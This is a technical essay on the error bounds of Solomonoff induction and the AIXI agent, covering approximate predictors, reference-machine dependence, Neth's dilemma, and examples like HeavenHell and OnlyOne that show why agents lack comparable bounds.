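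Hutter accepts that predictions for sequences shorter than a typical compiler can be arbitrary. His remedy is to put a record y of what people already know before the sequence x, so that the learner predicts what follows both. Rathmanner and Hutter suggest that y could in the extreme case contain all scientific knowledge, which would leave the choice of machine with little influence on predictions for x.

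On the xor machine, the learner learns nothing from the first m bits it sees. If the record y is at least m bits long, it contains all of those bits, so the learner's predictions for x no longer start at even odds. If y is shorter, the learner also learns nothing from the first bits of x. Hutter therefore claims this benefit only for "reasonable" machines, a term with no agreed formal definition in the field.

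## When do the errors come, and can the bound be known in advance?

A reasonable choice of reference machine helps keep the total number of errors small, but the theorem doesn't limit when they occur. A learner limited to 30 errors could make them all in its first 30 predictions, or make the last one after a billion correct predictions. Hutter concedes that after a fixed number of observations, the total bounds give no guarantee for the next prediction. The user can't calculate the bound in advance either, because K(μ) is not computable.

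### A source that changes once

Suppose a source prints T zeros and then ones forever. A program for it needs the number T and some fixed instructions, so K(μ) is K(T) plus a constant. A code for T that marks its own end takes at most about log₂ T + 2 log₂ log₂ T bits. For T = 982,093 this is about 29 bits, so the learner will make at most about 29 wrong guesses on this source, plus a constant.

During the zeros the learner becomes confident that the next symbol is another zero. Hutter proves how confident, for a row of ones, and the result holds equally with the symbols exchanged. If 0ⁿ stands for n zeros, then

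a · 2^-K(n) ≤ ξ(1 | 0ⁿ) ≤ b · 2^-K(n),

where a and b are positive constants that do not depend on n.

The lower limit comes from modifying each program that prints n zeros. The modified program starts with the shortest program for n and a fixed instruction to stop the original program after n symbols and print a 1. These additions make it longer by K(n) bits plus a constant, so it has about 2^-K(n) times the original program's weight.

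The proof of the upper limit uses the strings 1, 01, 001, 0001 and so on. No two of them can begin the same sequence, so their probabilities under ξ add up to at most one. A program can also approximate these probabilities from below. In any list of numbers with both properties, the nth number is at most 2^-K(n), up to a constant factor. Dividing by ξ(0ⁿ) changes only the constant, because ξ(0ⁿ) is at least the prior weight of the very simple source that outputs only zeros.

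For most n, 2^-K(n) is at most 1/n. So after 982,093 zeros, the learner thinks the chance that the next bit is 1 is roughly one in a million or less. It guesses 0, but the next bit is 1.

This single step adds about K(T) bits of log loss, and the learner's total loss is at most K(T) bits plus a constant. It can therefore make only a few more wrong guesses. The same argument limits confident errors on any deterministic source μ. Each time the learner gives the true symbol a probability of 2^-b or less, it loses at least b bits, so this can happen at most K(μ)/b times. If K(μ) = 1,000, the learner can give the true symbol a probability of 1/1,024 or less at most 100 times.

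The learner's confidence does not rise steadily, because K(n) is low for numbers with a short description. Rathmanner and Hutter point out that the learner assigns a higher probability to a change after 1,000,000 identical symbols than after 982,093, though a change is still very unlikely. Hutter finds this odd but not absurd, and recalls that people expected software failures on 1 January 2000.

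For other computable sequences, Hutter's upper bound on the probability of the wrong symbol at step n is 2^(2k − K(n)), up to a constant factor, where k is the length of the shortest program that prints the sequence so far. If k is 1,000, the bound is above one, and so rules nothing out, until K(n) passes 2,000, at which point n has nearly 600 digits.

A useful bound on when the errors occur requires a stronger assumption about the source. Hutter reports that if the learner's list contains only coins with a fixed computable bias, the expected squared Hellinger distance at step n is at most of order K(bias)/n. This assumption rules out a coin whose behavior changes after a million tosses.

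### How late can the change come?

T can be extremely large even when its complexity is low. For example, starting with 1 and repeatedly replacing the current number n with 2^n gives 2, 4, 16, 65,536 and then, in the fifth round, a number with 19,729 digits. A short program can do this, and raising the number of rounds to a thousand makes the program only a few bits longer.

Let B(k) be the largest number that any program of at most k bits prints before it stops. A source that changes after B(k) zeros has a complexity of at most k plus a constant. B eventually outgrows every computable function f, because for large k some program of at most k bits prints f(k) + 1 and stops. That program contains the instructions for f and the number k, which together take only a little more than log₂ k bits, plus a constant.

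B is a variant of the Busy Beaver function, which gives the longest time that a Turing machine with n internal states can run before it halts. Vitányi (2020) explains in *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?* that the original function also grows faster than any computable one. Its values are very hard to find even for tiny machines. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025) prove in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* that a halting machine with five states and two symbols runs for at most 47,176,870 steps. This was the first new Busy Beaver value in over 40 years, and the proof had to determine whether each of 181,385,789 machines halts.

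At five states, the number 47,176,870 still takes fewer bits to write in binary (26) than the machine's instruction table does (about 46). The theorem about B concerns large k, where B grows too fast for any notation that a program can decode.

Even a user who knew the exact value of K(μ) could not compute a step after which the errors must be over. A rule for doing so would be a computable function B of K(μ), and for large enough k, the source that changes after B(k) zeros would violate it. Legg (2018), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, counts a predictor as having learned a sequence if its errors end at some step, but adds that we might not know which step.

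### Why the user cannot compute K(μ)

No program can compute the complexity of every string. If one could, it could be built into a second program that goes through all strings in order and prints the first with a complexity of at least one million bits. If the second program were 10,000 bits long, it would print a string that no program under a million bits can print, which is a contradiction. A longer complexity calculator would only require a higher threshold. *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010) presents the argument as a counterpart of Berry's paradox, about "the smallest number that no phrase of under twenty words describes". The argument also works for environments, for instance all those that print some string and then zeros forever.

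A search for ever shorter programs eventually reaches K. Vitányi describes a procedure that runs every program up to a certain length for t steps, increases t, and records the shortest program that has printed the string. The user cannot tell when the search has succeeded, because a shorter program that is still running may also print the string. Nobody can compute the step at which the search reaches K, just as nobody can compute the step at which the learner's errors end.

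Vitányi's procedure needs the whole string, but someone relying on a predictor has only its beginning. A million zeros fit "zeros forever", which has a complexity of a few bits, but they also fit a source that will print a thousand random bits next. So the data never put an upper limit on K(μ). They could at most put a lower limit on it, since a deterministic source can't be much simpler than its own output. But *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* shows that any computable function that never exceeds K stays below some fixed number, so the lower limits it gives can't exceed that number either.

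An upper limit has to come from knowledge about the source. The length of any program for μ is such a limit, but a user who has such a program hardly needs the learner, because they can predict with the program directly. For deterministic sequences, Legg describes how the user can count the symbols seen so far, run the program until it has printed one more, and predict that symbol. If μ is random, its program gives the true probabilities.

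A user who knows the size of the program but not its contents is an exception. If a sealed device takes no input and its program fits into one kilobyte, K(μ) is at most 8,192 bits plus the length of a simulator for the device. The learner would be useful here, and the user would know its error bound in advance, but not when the errors would come.

### What does a good record buy?

A long run without errors does not necessarily mean that few errors remain. One can test whether it does with the current weight of the true environment, w_μ μ(x)/ξ(x), where x is the record so far. Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2007) observe in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* that restarting the proof of the total bound after x limits the expected remaining log loss to the logarithm of one over this weight.

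On a deterministic source, the weight of μ rises only when the learner incurs log loss. In the toy example, alternation has a weight of 0.8 after the learner's one wrong guess. The bound then allows at most log₂(1/0.8), or 0.32 bits, of further loss, which is too little for another wrong guess. On the source with T zeros, the learner loses only a few bits before the switch, so after T correct predictions the bound still allows about K(T) bits of loss.

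Chernov and colleagues ask how much of μ the record reveals. Their first theorem concerns a record x of length l. It limits the expected future error, for instance the squared gaps over all symbols, to

(K(μ | x) + K(l)) · ln 2,

plus a constant. K(μ | x) is the length of the shortest program that produces μ when it can read x. The proof compares the learner with a rival that copies it up to step l and then weights each source ν by 2^-K(ν | x). A program for the rival needs only the number l, so the rival has a weight of about 2^-K(l) on the learner's own list. The learner's log loss can exceed the rival's by at most about K(l) bits.

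Their example is a source that repeats one picture forever, where each symbol is a picture of 512 × 512 pixels in 24-bit colour. A typical picture of this kind has a complexity of about 6.3 million bits, and so does the source. After the first picture, a program for μ only has to copy what it has read. K(μ | x) and K(1) are constants, so the expected future error is also at most a constant.

The first theorem gives a looser bound for other records because its K(l) term tends to grow with the record's length l, even when nothing depends on that length. Without this term, however, the theorem would be false. Suppose the record x consists of T zeros and the zeros are about to end. A program can find T by measuring x, so K(μ | x) is close to zero just before the learner's big error. The learner cannot find T this way because it does not know that the zeros are about to end.

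The second theorem removes this loophole. It limits the expected future error to

(K_*(μ | x*) + K(⌈d⌉)) · ln 2,

again plus a constant, where ⌈d⌉ is d rounded up to a whole number. K_*(μ | x*) is the length of the shortest program that produces μ while reading the record as a stream, without being told where it stops. Such a program has to give the same answer however the record continues, so K_* can only fall as data arrive. Zeros alone do not lower it by more than a constant. If a program could produce μ from a stream of zeros, a few extra instructions could supply the zeros, and the result would be a program for μ that needs no data.

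The second term measures how untypical the record is:

d = log₂(ξ(x)/μ(x)).

If a fair coin lands heads 100 times in a row, μ(x) is 2^-100, but the learner assigns the record a fairly high probability, so d is close to 100. The learner then gives heads a high probability on the next toss, and it predicts badly until enough tails have arrived. Such records are rare, since the chance that d exceeds b at a given step is at most 2^-b. The theorem's bound includes the complexity of d rather than d itself, and that complexity is about 12 bits when d is 100. Chernov and colleagues show that the term is still needed, because on some records the expected future error exceeds the original K(μ) bound.

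The table gives approximate remaining bounds, omitting constants and the factor of ln 2. The coin's bias has 1,000 random binary digits.

| Source | Record so far | Bound at the start | Bound after the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| One picture, repeated | one picture | 6.3 million bits | a constant |
| Zeros until T, then ones, with K(T) = 50 | T zeros | 50 bits | 50 bits |
| The same | T zeros and a 1 | 50 bits | 11 bits |
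| Coin with a 1,000-digit bias | a million tosses | 1,000 bits | 990 bits |

In the third row, a program can determine from the first 1 where the zeros ended, so the error supplies the missing information. Here d is about −50, and the 11 bits come from the complexity of d.

The coin shows that a large remaining bound need not mean a large error in any one prediction. A million tosses fix the bias to within about 1/1,000, or ten binary digits. Each further digit takes about four times as many tosses as the one before and adds about one bit of log loss. The remaining 990 bits are spread over about 2^2000 tosses, so no single prediction is far off. A deterministic source with the same remaining bound could instead concentrate all 990 bits in a single late switch.

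The remaining bound shrinks when the record contains the rule for the future and stays near K(μ) when the future depends on something that has not yet appeared. Rathmanner and Hutter connect this with Hume's principle that the future will resemble the past. The theorem gives a small bound only where this principle holds, though it does not assume the principle. The user can't check whether the principle holds, because both terms of the bound contain the unknown μ.

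The learner's own probabilities also show that a run of zeros is weak evidence about the distant future. After N zeros, the chance of a 1 at the next step is at most about 1/N for most N. The chance that a 1 appears at some later step is at least about 2^-K(n), where n is the simplest number above N. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* shows that the complexity of this simplest number grows more slowly than any unbounded computable function. After a million zeros, the source that switches at the 19,729-digit number has the same weight relative to "zeros forever" as it had at the start.

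### One error can cost more than all the others

The bounds so far either count all errors equally or assume, as Hutter's loss bound does, that no single loss exceeds 1. If losses can reach $10,000, one has to divide them by 10,000 to apply the theorem, then multiply the resulting bound by 10,000.

Suppose an operator uses a learner to forecast every second whether a power surge is coming. Disconnecting the equipment costs $1, and a surge that hits it while connected costs $10,000. A learner that takes these costs into account disconnects the equipment whenever it puts the probability of a surge above 1 in 10,000. If the first surge comes after 982,093 quiet seconds, or about 11 days, the learner gives it a probability of about one in a million or less, so the equipment stays connected and the operator loses $10,000.

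This loss is well within the bound. With K(μ) = 29, the term 2 ln 2 · K(μ) is about 40, which corresponds to about $400,000. The guarantee is therefore useful only to an operator who could survive many losses of the worst size. The operator must also be able to replace the equipment and carry on, which is not possible when an action is irreversible. If the loss from a single error has no maximum, there is nothing to divide by, and a finite bound on the errors does not limit the total loss.

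## What happens to the constant when the mixture is only approximated?

The bound of about K(μ) holds for the exact mixture, which is not computable. A predictor that approximates the mixture can also have a finite total error, but the constant in its bound may contain 2^K(μ) instead of K(μ). If K(μ) is 40 bits, 2^K(μ) is about a trillion.

### Keeping only the best description

The simplest approximation uses only one environment at each step, the ν with the largest value of w_ν ν(x), where x is the data so far. With w_ν = 2^-K(ν), this environment gives the shortest combined description of itself and the data, so the method is called minimum description length (MDL). Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction*, point out that much of machine learning works roughly like this. Someone who trains a neural network with a penalty on complexity, and then predicts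 with that network alone, is searching for a single best description.

Poland and Hutter prove that the squared gaps still have a finite sum. Their bound for the best version of the method is 1/w_μ + ln(1/w_μ), compared with ln(1/w_μ) for the mixture.

In their example, N environments have equal weights. The true one prints ones forever. The others start with ones and then switch to zeros forever, with one environment switching at each of N − 1 consecutive steps. When k environments still fit the data before one of these steps, the mixture assigns probability 1/k to a 0, because exactly one of them predicts it. The MDL predictor instead compares the best description of the data followed by a 0 with the best description of the data followed by a 1. Both have weight 1/N, so it assigns probability 1/2 to each symbol at all N − 1 steps. For N = 1,024, which corresponds to a complexity of 10 bits,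 its squared errors in probability, summed over both symbols and all steps, total about 512, compared with about 1.3 for the mixture.

The inequality behind the original proof still holds here, because the largest term is at least w_μ μ(x). But the values for the two possible next symbols add up to more than one, so the learner has to rescale them. In this example, each rescaling halves the probability of the true symbol.

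Predictions can be good even when the constant is exponential. *On the Convergence Speed of MDL Predictions for Bernoulli Sequences* (Poland and Hutter, 2004) gives the example of a fair coin whose rivals on the list have probabilities of heads of 3/4, 5/8, 9/16 and so on, all with the same weight of 2^-K. The total squared error is at least (2^K − 5)/84, or about 12,500 for K = 20. But the expected squared error at step n is at most of order K/n, so most of that total comes from tiny errors very late in the sequence. Someone using the predictor early on would hardly notice them, but would immediately notice the problem in the switching example, where the predictor gives even odds from the first step.

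### Any predictor that comes close

Li and Teng consider any approximate predictor ρ, however it is built. On sequences produced by environments drawn from the prior, the total log loss of ρ exceeds that of ξ by an average equal to the relative entropy of ξ from ρ. This average excess is at most η bits. No predictor has a lower average log loss than ξ, and training usually aims to minimise average log loss, so η also limits how far training has fallen short of its optimum.

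If S is the total expected squared gap over all symbols in environment μ, their first theorem is

S ≤ 1.1 · (log₂(1/w_μ) + η/w_μ),

where 1.1 is a rounded value of e ln 2/(e − 1). For the universal prior, the right-hand side is of order K(μ) + η · 2^K(μ).

The bound divides by w_μ because only a fraction w_μ of the draws come from μ. If all the excess log loss falls on those draws, it averages η/w_μ there. The proof makes this exact by tagging each sequence x from ξ with probability w_μ μ(x)/ξ(x), the current weight of μ. The tagged sequences then have distribution μ. Applying the same tagging rule to sequences from ρ leaves the relative entropy between ξ and ρ unchanged. By the chain rule, the tagged sequences contribute w_μ times their own relative entropy to this total, so their own relative entropy is at most η/w_μ.

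The remaining step, from the tagged sequences of ρ back to ρ itself, adds a term of log₂(1/r), where r is the fraction of ρ's sequences that are tagged. If r is close to w_μ, this term is roughly the usual log₂(1/w_μ). A much smaller r would use up part of η, and the constant in front covers that case.

If K(μ) = 40 and η is one millionth of a bit, then, ignoring constants, the bound is 40 for the exact mixture and about 1.1 million for the approximation.

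| K(μ), the bound for the exact mixture | Extra term η · 2^K(μ) for η = 10^-6 | η at which the extra term equals K(μ) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| 20 | 1 | 2 · 10^-5 |
| 30 | 1,074 | 3 · 10^-8 |
| 40 | 1.1 million | 4 · 10^-11 |
| 50 | 1.1 billion | 4 · 10^-14 |

### An error hidden behind a rare prefix

A better proof could not remove the extra term. Suppose μ generates one fixed sequence. Let y be a prefix of that sequence and q = ξ(y) its probability under the mixture. Let ρ make the same predictions as ξ except at the next N steps of the sequence after y, where ρ assigns probability 1/2 to each of 0 and 1.

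A sequence from ξ begins with y with probability q, and each altered step adds at most one bit of excess. The average excess from N altered steps is therefore at most qN, so a limit of η permits η/q altered steps. But if μ is the true environment, y is certain to appear. ρ then gives each outcome probability 1/2 at every altered step, which adds 1/2 to the sum of squared gaps each time. With q = 2^-40 and η = 10^-6, a learner that may already have worked out the rule predicts the next 1,099,511 steps as if they were coin flips, and the squared gaps add up to about 550,000.

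Since q is never below w_μ, the approximation does the most harm when the prefix has a probability close to w_μ, and so already contains nearly all the information about μ. Li and Teng find infinitely many environments with such a prefix. Each outputs m ones, a zero, m patternless bits and then zeros forever. By the end of the patternless bits, the exact learner has incurred nearly all the log loss that its bound allows, but the altered predictor will keep predicting at even odds for about η · 2^K(μ) more steps. The bound is therefore tight up to a constant factor for these environments.

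Each environment in this theorem has its own worst predictor. A single ρ can fail in many environments, but they must share the allowance η, for example with η/2 for the first, η/4 for the second and so on. No ordinary training method is designed to direct errors at one environment in this way. But training does little to correct errors on sequences that almost never occur, and a low average loss is no evidence that such errors are absent.

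The paper is a preprint. Li and Teng disclose in the acknowledgments that they used AI tools to develop and draft all the proofs, and say they then checked and revised them. The rare-prefix argument, at least, is short enough to check by hand.

### Why an average can look fine

If the true environment is drawn at random from the prior, approximating the mixture adds almost no error. Li and Teng prove that the total squared error of ρ then exceeds that of ξ by at most ln 2 · η on average, which is less than a millionth in the running example.

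This is because ξ's prediction at each step is the weighted mean of the environments' predictions. The mean squared distance from a set of points to any other point equals their mean squared distance to their own mean, plus the squared distance between that mean and the other point. Summed over all steps, the first term is the average error of ξ, and the second is the gap between ξ and ρ, which η bounds. The environment with an extra error of 550,000 has weight 2^-40, so it adds only 0.0000005 to the average. Li and Teng think this may help explain how language models can score well on broad benchmarks and still do badly on rare tasks.

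The result depends somewhat on the measure of error. For squared Hellinger distance, the average excess can be of order √η, which is a thousandth when η is a millionth.

Most users face something between the prior's own mix of environments and a single unlucky one. Suppose the environments they meet follow different weights w′, none of them more than C times the corresponding weight in the training prior. Compared with the exact mixture for w′, the average excess of ρ is at most

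ln 2 · (√(log₂ C) + √(Cη))².

When the weights are the same, C is 1 and the formula again gives ln 2 · η. When all the test weight is on μ, C is 1/w_μ and the bound has the same order as the first theorem's, with a slightly better constant. In the running example this bound is 771,000, not far above the 550,000 that the rare prefix gives if its probability is close to w_μ.

For a family of environments that together hold a thousandth of the prior weight, C is 1,000 and the bound is about 7. Nearly all of that comes from log₂ C, which also appears in the exact mixture's bound. Predictions can therefore be good on average across a family even if each member has a tiny weight, though they may still be poor for any one member.

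A designer who knows which rare environments matter can reserve a fraction λ of the training sequences for them. The extra term for that group is then of order η/λ, whatever weight the group had before. If η is a millionth of a bit and λ is 1%, the extra term is about a ten-thousandth of a bit.

Li and Teng also explore two changes to what training minimises. If the training sequences carry category labels, the designer can limit the excess log loss in each category separately, which removes the division by the category's weight. The second change is to minimise the average of the log loss raised to a power p, which makes rare large losses count for more. The extra term falls from η/w_μ to (η/w_μ)^(1/p), though the two values of η are not directly comparable because η now measures excess in the new loss. If η had the same numerical value, p = 2 would reduce the term from 1.1 million to about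 1,050. This second change also adds a term of order log(n + 1) for a run of n steps, so the bound is no longer finite over an endless run.

### The reference machine again

A change of reference machine is also a shift of weights. If complexities on two machines differ by at most c bits in either direction, the prior weights differ by a factor of at most 4^c. One factor of 2^c comes from the complexities, and rescaling both sets of weights to add up to one can contribute another. For a predictor trained on one machine's prior and tested on the other's, Li and Teng obtain an average excess of order

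c + 4^c η.

For the exact mixture, the bound has only the first term, the compiler constant. With η = 10^-6, the second term overtakes the first at c = 12. The shortest published interpreter discussed earlier is 124 bits long, and at c = 124 the second term exceeds 10^68, so the bound is too large to rule anything out. But this is only an upper bound. The lower bound from rare prefixes applies to single environments and does not show that the average over a whole second prior can get near 4^c η.

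### Networks trained on random programs

In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) tried to train an approximation of this kind. They generated random programs in a variant of Brainfuck, ran each for up to 1,000 steps, and trained neural networks to predict the outputs, which were at most 256 symbols long. A network that minimised the average log loss perfectly would make the same predictions as the Bayesian mixture over these time-limited programs.

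Grau-Moya and colleagues tested the networks on 6,000 sequences and measured accuracy and cumulative regret, which is the total excess log loss over a predictor that knows the source. They could not compute the log loss of Solomonoff induction for comparison, so they used an upper bound on it. To get this bound, they removed redundant instructions from the program that generated each output and used the length of what remained. Every network had a lower log loss than this bound, which they call rather loose. Larger networks had lower regret, and regret rose with program length, as expected from a bound that grows with K(μ).

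They also trained networks on simpler sources, for which a computer can calculate the optimal mixture. The largest Transformer (the architecture behind most language models) and the largest LSTM (an older design that reads a sequence one symbol at a time) matched or nearly matched the optimal predictor on these sources. Training Transformers on program output slightly improved their accuracy on a separate set of algorithmic tasks. On sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times the training length, the Transformers failed and the LSTMs did best.

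All these figures are averages, so they bear on the average-case theorem but provide little evidence about any single rare source. Training used 64 million sequences, in 500,000 batches of 128. The chance that a particular source with a prior weight of 2^-40 produced any of them is about 1 in 17,000, and its chance of appearing in the test set is far lower. The experiment also doesn't give a value for η, because calculating η would require the log loss of the mixture itself. Grau-Moya and colleagues state that they cannot guarantee that the networks share the universality of Solomonoff induction.

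According to Li and Teng, Genewein and colleagues' follow-up paper, *Algorithmic compression via pretrained neural networks* (2026), treats such training as a way of learning to compress data. Li and Teng credit the paper with identifying imperfect training as an important open problem, which their own theorems address.

### Neth's dilemma

*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) argues that two standard defenses of Solomonoff induction undermine each other. When critics object that the predictions depend on the reference machine, defenders answer that the predictors for any two machines converge as data arrive. When critics object that no computer can run the method, defenders answer that a computer can approximate it.

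The convergence theorem requires the two priors to agree on which events have probability zero. Exact universal priors do agree, because each is at least a constant fraction of the other. Computable approximations do not, as the philosopher Hilary Putnam's 1963 argument shows. For any computable predictor, we can construct a sequence by always choosing the symbol to which the predictor gives the lower probability, or 0 if there is a tie. This sequence is computable because the predictor is, but the predictor never gives the next symbol a probability above 1/2, so it gives the whole infinite sequence a probability of zero.

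A second approximation excludes a different sequence, and it may give positive probability to the one that the first excludes. Neth gives the example of a predictor that treats every sequence as fair coin flips. It gives probability zero to the endless sequence of zeros, but another computable predictor could be certain of that sequence. Their predictions would not converge, however many zeros appeared. He cites a theorem by Nielsen and Stewart that if one prior gives positive probability to something another prior excludes, it must also give positive probability to the two approaching maximal disagreement as they are updated on the same data.

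One could admit only approximations that agree on which events have probability zero, but they would then all exclude some of the same computable sequences in advance. Neth objects that a universal prior was meant to avoid this kind of assumption. A referee suggested instead that a person's real prior is the exact one and the approximations are only tools for calculating with it. Neth grants that this would work if anyone could hold an uncomputable prior, but he doubts that a physical system can.

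I find the dilemma convincing for endless runs.

 

Li and Teng's theorems give a partial answer for finite runs. If two predictors are both within η of the same mixture, the expected sum of the squared differences between their predictions is at most 4 ln 2 · η for sequences drawn from that mixture. They can disagree for a long time in a rare environment, but they hardly differ on typical data. If the approximations start from different reference machines, the bound again includes the 4^c term.

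Putnam's argument also limits the scope of the first theorem. On its own blind-spot sequence, a computable ρ has squared gaps of at least 1/2 at nearly every step, so their sum is infinite. By the theorem, the sum would be finite if η were finite, so no computable predictor has a finite η relative to the universal mixture over an endless run. For these predictors, the bound applies only to a fixed number of steps, with η measured over those steps.

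This effect alone may be far too slow to matter. It makes η grow at least in proportion to the number of steps, but the rate is roughly the prior weight of the blind-spot sequence, which can be as low as about 2^-8192 per step for a one-kilobyte predictor. The Transformers that failed at 1,024 symbols did so instead because their predictions got worse as soon as the sequences were longer than those they had trained on.

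## Why does no comparable bound hold for agents that act?

The predictor's bound also applies to AIXI's predictions about the consequences of its own actions, which have a finite total error of order log(1/w_μ), but no such bound holds for the reward it loses. This is because some bad actions can't be undone, and the agent may learn almost nothing about other actions from the result of one. Even where the loss is finite, it can grow with 1/w_μ. For an environment with a 20-bit description, and so a prior weight of 2^-20, that means about a million failures instead of 20.

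### Predictions about the agent's own actions

An agent that follows a fixed policy chooses its actions from the history alone, so the observations and rewards it receives form a stream like those in sequence prediction. For any such policy, ξ assigns this stream at least w_μ times its true probability, so the expected squared gaps again total at most ln(1/w_μ).

The decision bounds for forecasting assumed that the learner's choices do not influence the data. An agent's choices do, but this proof compares ξ with μ only on the data that the agent's own actions produce, so it gives no information about the data that better actions would have produced. Leike and Hutter trace the result to Theorem 5.36 of Hutter's 2005 book and stress that it holds only on-policy, meaning for the actions AIXI takes.

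AIXI also learns the value of its own policy. The value it expects under ξ converges to the true value with probability one. With geometric discounting, and a mixture whose probabilities add up to one, one can even derive a finite total. The error in the value at any step is at most the discounted sum of the expected errors in the predictions still to come. Squaring and adding up gives a total expected squared error of at most

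ln(1/w_μ) / (2(1 − γ)²).

For K(μ) = 1,000 and γ = 0.99, this bound is about 3.5 million, so the expected value can be off by more than 0.1 at no more than about 350 million steps on average. The bound is loose, but it still depends on the prior weight only through its logarithm.

The policy can still be a bad one. Suppose an agent has two buttons. The left one always gives a reward of 0.5, and the right one gives either 1 every time or 0 every time. If γ = 0.99, an agent that maximises expected value will try the right button only if it assigns a weight above about 1% to the hypothesis that the right button gives 1. Suppose this hypothesis is true, but the agent's prior weight for it is 0.5%. The agent then presses the left button forever. It predicts every reward correctly and knows the exact value of its policy, yet it loses half the available reward at every step. The weight stays at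 0.5% because both hypotheses make the same predictions about the left button.

Hutter identifies this gap in his own theory, noting that AIXI's choices can approach the best ones only if ξ also converges to μ for the actions it doesn't take. If the agent plans only a limited number of steps ahead, it is enough that the error on any alternative action never exceeds a constant times the error on the action taken. The fraction of AIXI's choices that are seriously wrong then tends to zero. But Hutter adds that some relevant environments violate this condition, and Leike and Hutter point out that a universal prior does not in general make the agent explore enough to fill the gap.

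### A first action that cannot be undone

Hutter's HeavenHell example has two environments and two actions, 0 and 1. In one environment, starting with action 0 leads to heaven, where every reward is 1, and starting with action 1 leads to hell, where every reward is 0. In the other environment, these outcomes are reversed. The agent's later actions have no effect.

An agent that knew the environment would have a value of 1. A policy that always starts with the same action has a value of 0 in one of the two environments. A policy that picks its first action by tossing a fair coin has an expected value of 0.5 in both, which is the most any policy can guarantee. A preference for simplicity doesn't help, because the two environments have almost equally short programs.

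The agent learns quickly here. With equal prior weights, it knows from the first reward which environment it is in, and it has made at most one wrong prediction, within the limit of log₂(1/w_μ) = 1. A predictor choosing between "all zeros" and "all ones" would also make at most one error and then always be right. The agent in hell also predicts correctly after the first reward, but it can no longer use what it has learned.

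Longer chains of such choices are worse. Suppose the agent must enter a code of 20 binary digits, and any wrong digit leads to hell. A deterministic policy enters the same digits in every environment until one of them is wrong, so it reaches heaven in only one of the 1,048,576 possible environments. An agent that tosses a coin for each digit has about a one in a million chance of reaching heaven. A predictor of the same 20 digits makes at most 20 errors, and those errors have no further consequences.

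Hutter concludes that no policy can come close to the best total reward in every environment, so nobody should expect AIXI to do so. He proposes a more lenient measure that compares AIXI's action at each step with the action an informed agent would take after the same history. A wrong first move in HeavenHell then counts as one wrong decision rather than the loss of all future reward. He finds this fairer because the agent had too little information to decide correctly. That may be the right way to judge an agent's reasoning, but an early deployer still bears the full loss.

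### Failures that rule out one hypothesis at a time

Allowing the agent to try again does not restore the predictor's bound. In Hutter's OnlyOne example, the agent chooses among a large number N of actions at each step. One action always earns a reward of 1, and the others always earn 0. The possible environments differ only in which action earns the reward. Hutter limits the list to actions whose numbers have no description much shorter than the numbers themselves, so N is about 2^K(μ).

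The agent has to try one action after another. Whatever order it chooses, there is an environment in which the right action comes last, so the agent fails N − 1 times before finding it.

For N = 2^20, specifying the environment takes about 20 bits. A predictor that had to guess the 20 binary digits of the right action's number, and learned the correct digit after each guess, would make at most 20 errors. The agent may fail 1,048,575 times before it finds the right action, which would take about 12 days at one try per second.

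In OnlyOne, the agent still fails about 524,000 times on average if all the environments are equally likely, which is about half as many failures as in the worst case. For the approximate predictors that Li and Teng studied, averaging over the prior removed nearly all of the extra error.

An agent can learn much less from a failure than a predictor does. A predictor's wrong guess rules out hypotheses with at least half of the total weight, while a failed try in OnlyOne rules out only one of N hypotheses. With N = 1,048,576, the first failure raises the weight of the true environment from 1/1,048,576 to 1/1,048,575, a gain of about 0.0000014 bits.

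The agent forecasts its failures accurately throughout a million steps without reward. When k actions remain, it expects the next one to succeed with probability 1/k. The squared gaps for the whole search are then 1/N², 1/(N − 1)² and so on up to 1/4, and they add up to less than 0.65, well below the prediction bound of 6.9.

More informative feedback would greatly reduce the number of failures. If the agent learned after each failed try whether its guess was too high or too low, it could halve the remaining candidates every time and would fail at most 20 times.

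In some simple problems, 1/w_μ is also an upper limit on the number of failures. Suppose that μ is deterministic, that at every step one action earns 1 and the others earn 0, and that the agent considers only its next reward. The agent then chooses the action with the most prior weight behind it, counting only hypotheses that fit the history and predict a reward for that action. The right action always has at least w_μ behind it, because the true environment is one of these hypotheses. A wrong action must therefore have at least w_μ behind it to be chosen, and its failure rules out all the hypotheses that predicted a reward for it. Since the weights add up to at most 1, this can happen at most 1/w_μ times.

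Hutter counts programs in a similar way to bound AIXI's errors in sequence prediction, where each action is a guess at the next bit and a correct guess earns a reward of 1. His bound is of order 2^K(μ), whereas Solomonoff's predictor makes at most about K(μ) errors on the same task.

The halving argument fails for AIXI because the two probabilities the agent compares need not add up to one. Solomonoff's predictor compares the probabilities of 0 and 1, which do add up to one, so a wrong guess removes at least half the weight. AIXI compares the probability of a reward after guessing 0 with the probability of a reward after guessing 1. These could be 1% and 0.9% if most of the weight is on environments that give no reward whatever the agent does. A wrong guess then removes only 1% of the weight.

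Here the exponential bound may be an artefact of the proof. AIXI can infer the correct bit from the reward, so it gets the same feedback as a predictor. Hutter suspects that a bound of order K(μ) holds, though he calls his arguments weak. He could not construct a sequence on which AIXI makes more errors than that. In OnlyOne, by contrast, no agent can avoid making exponentially many errors.

From these examples Hutter concludes that no useful bound for agents depends on K(μ) alone. A bound of 2^K(μ) is uninformative because he is interested in far fewer than 2^K(μ) steps. He doesn't consider this a flaw in AIXI, because every agent that does not favour the true environment from the start does badly in these examples. A useful bound would have to apply to a narrower class of problems or use some other property of the environment, such as that its responses depend only on the last few steps.

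### When the history reveals the environment

Hutter also argues that an exponential bound can become useful later. If the history h contains most of the information about μ, then K(μ | h), the length of the shortest program that computes μ when given h, is small. The bound on all future errors then falls from about 2^K(μ) at the start to about 2^K(μ | h).

In OnlyOne with N = 2^20, suppose the agent's first observation contains some of the 20 binary digits of the right action's number.

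| Digits revealed | Most failed tries left for the agent | Most wrong guesses left for a predictor of the digits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,048,575 | 20 |
| 5 | 32,767 | 15 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10 |
| 15 | 31 | 5 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 |

Each digit given in advance saves the predictor at most one error but halves the agent's search, so advance information helps the agent far more in this kind of problem. A designer can supply such information, and Hutter uses a similar argument to explain how AIXI could learn from a teacher's examples.

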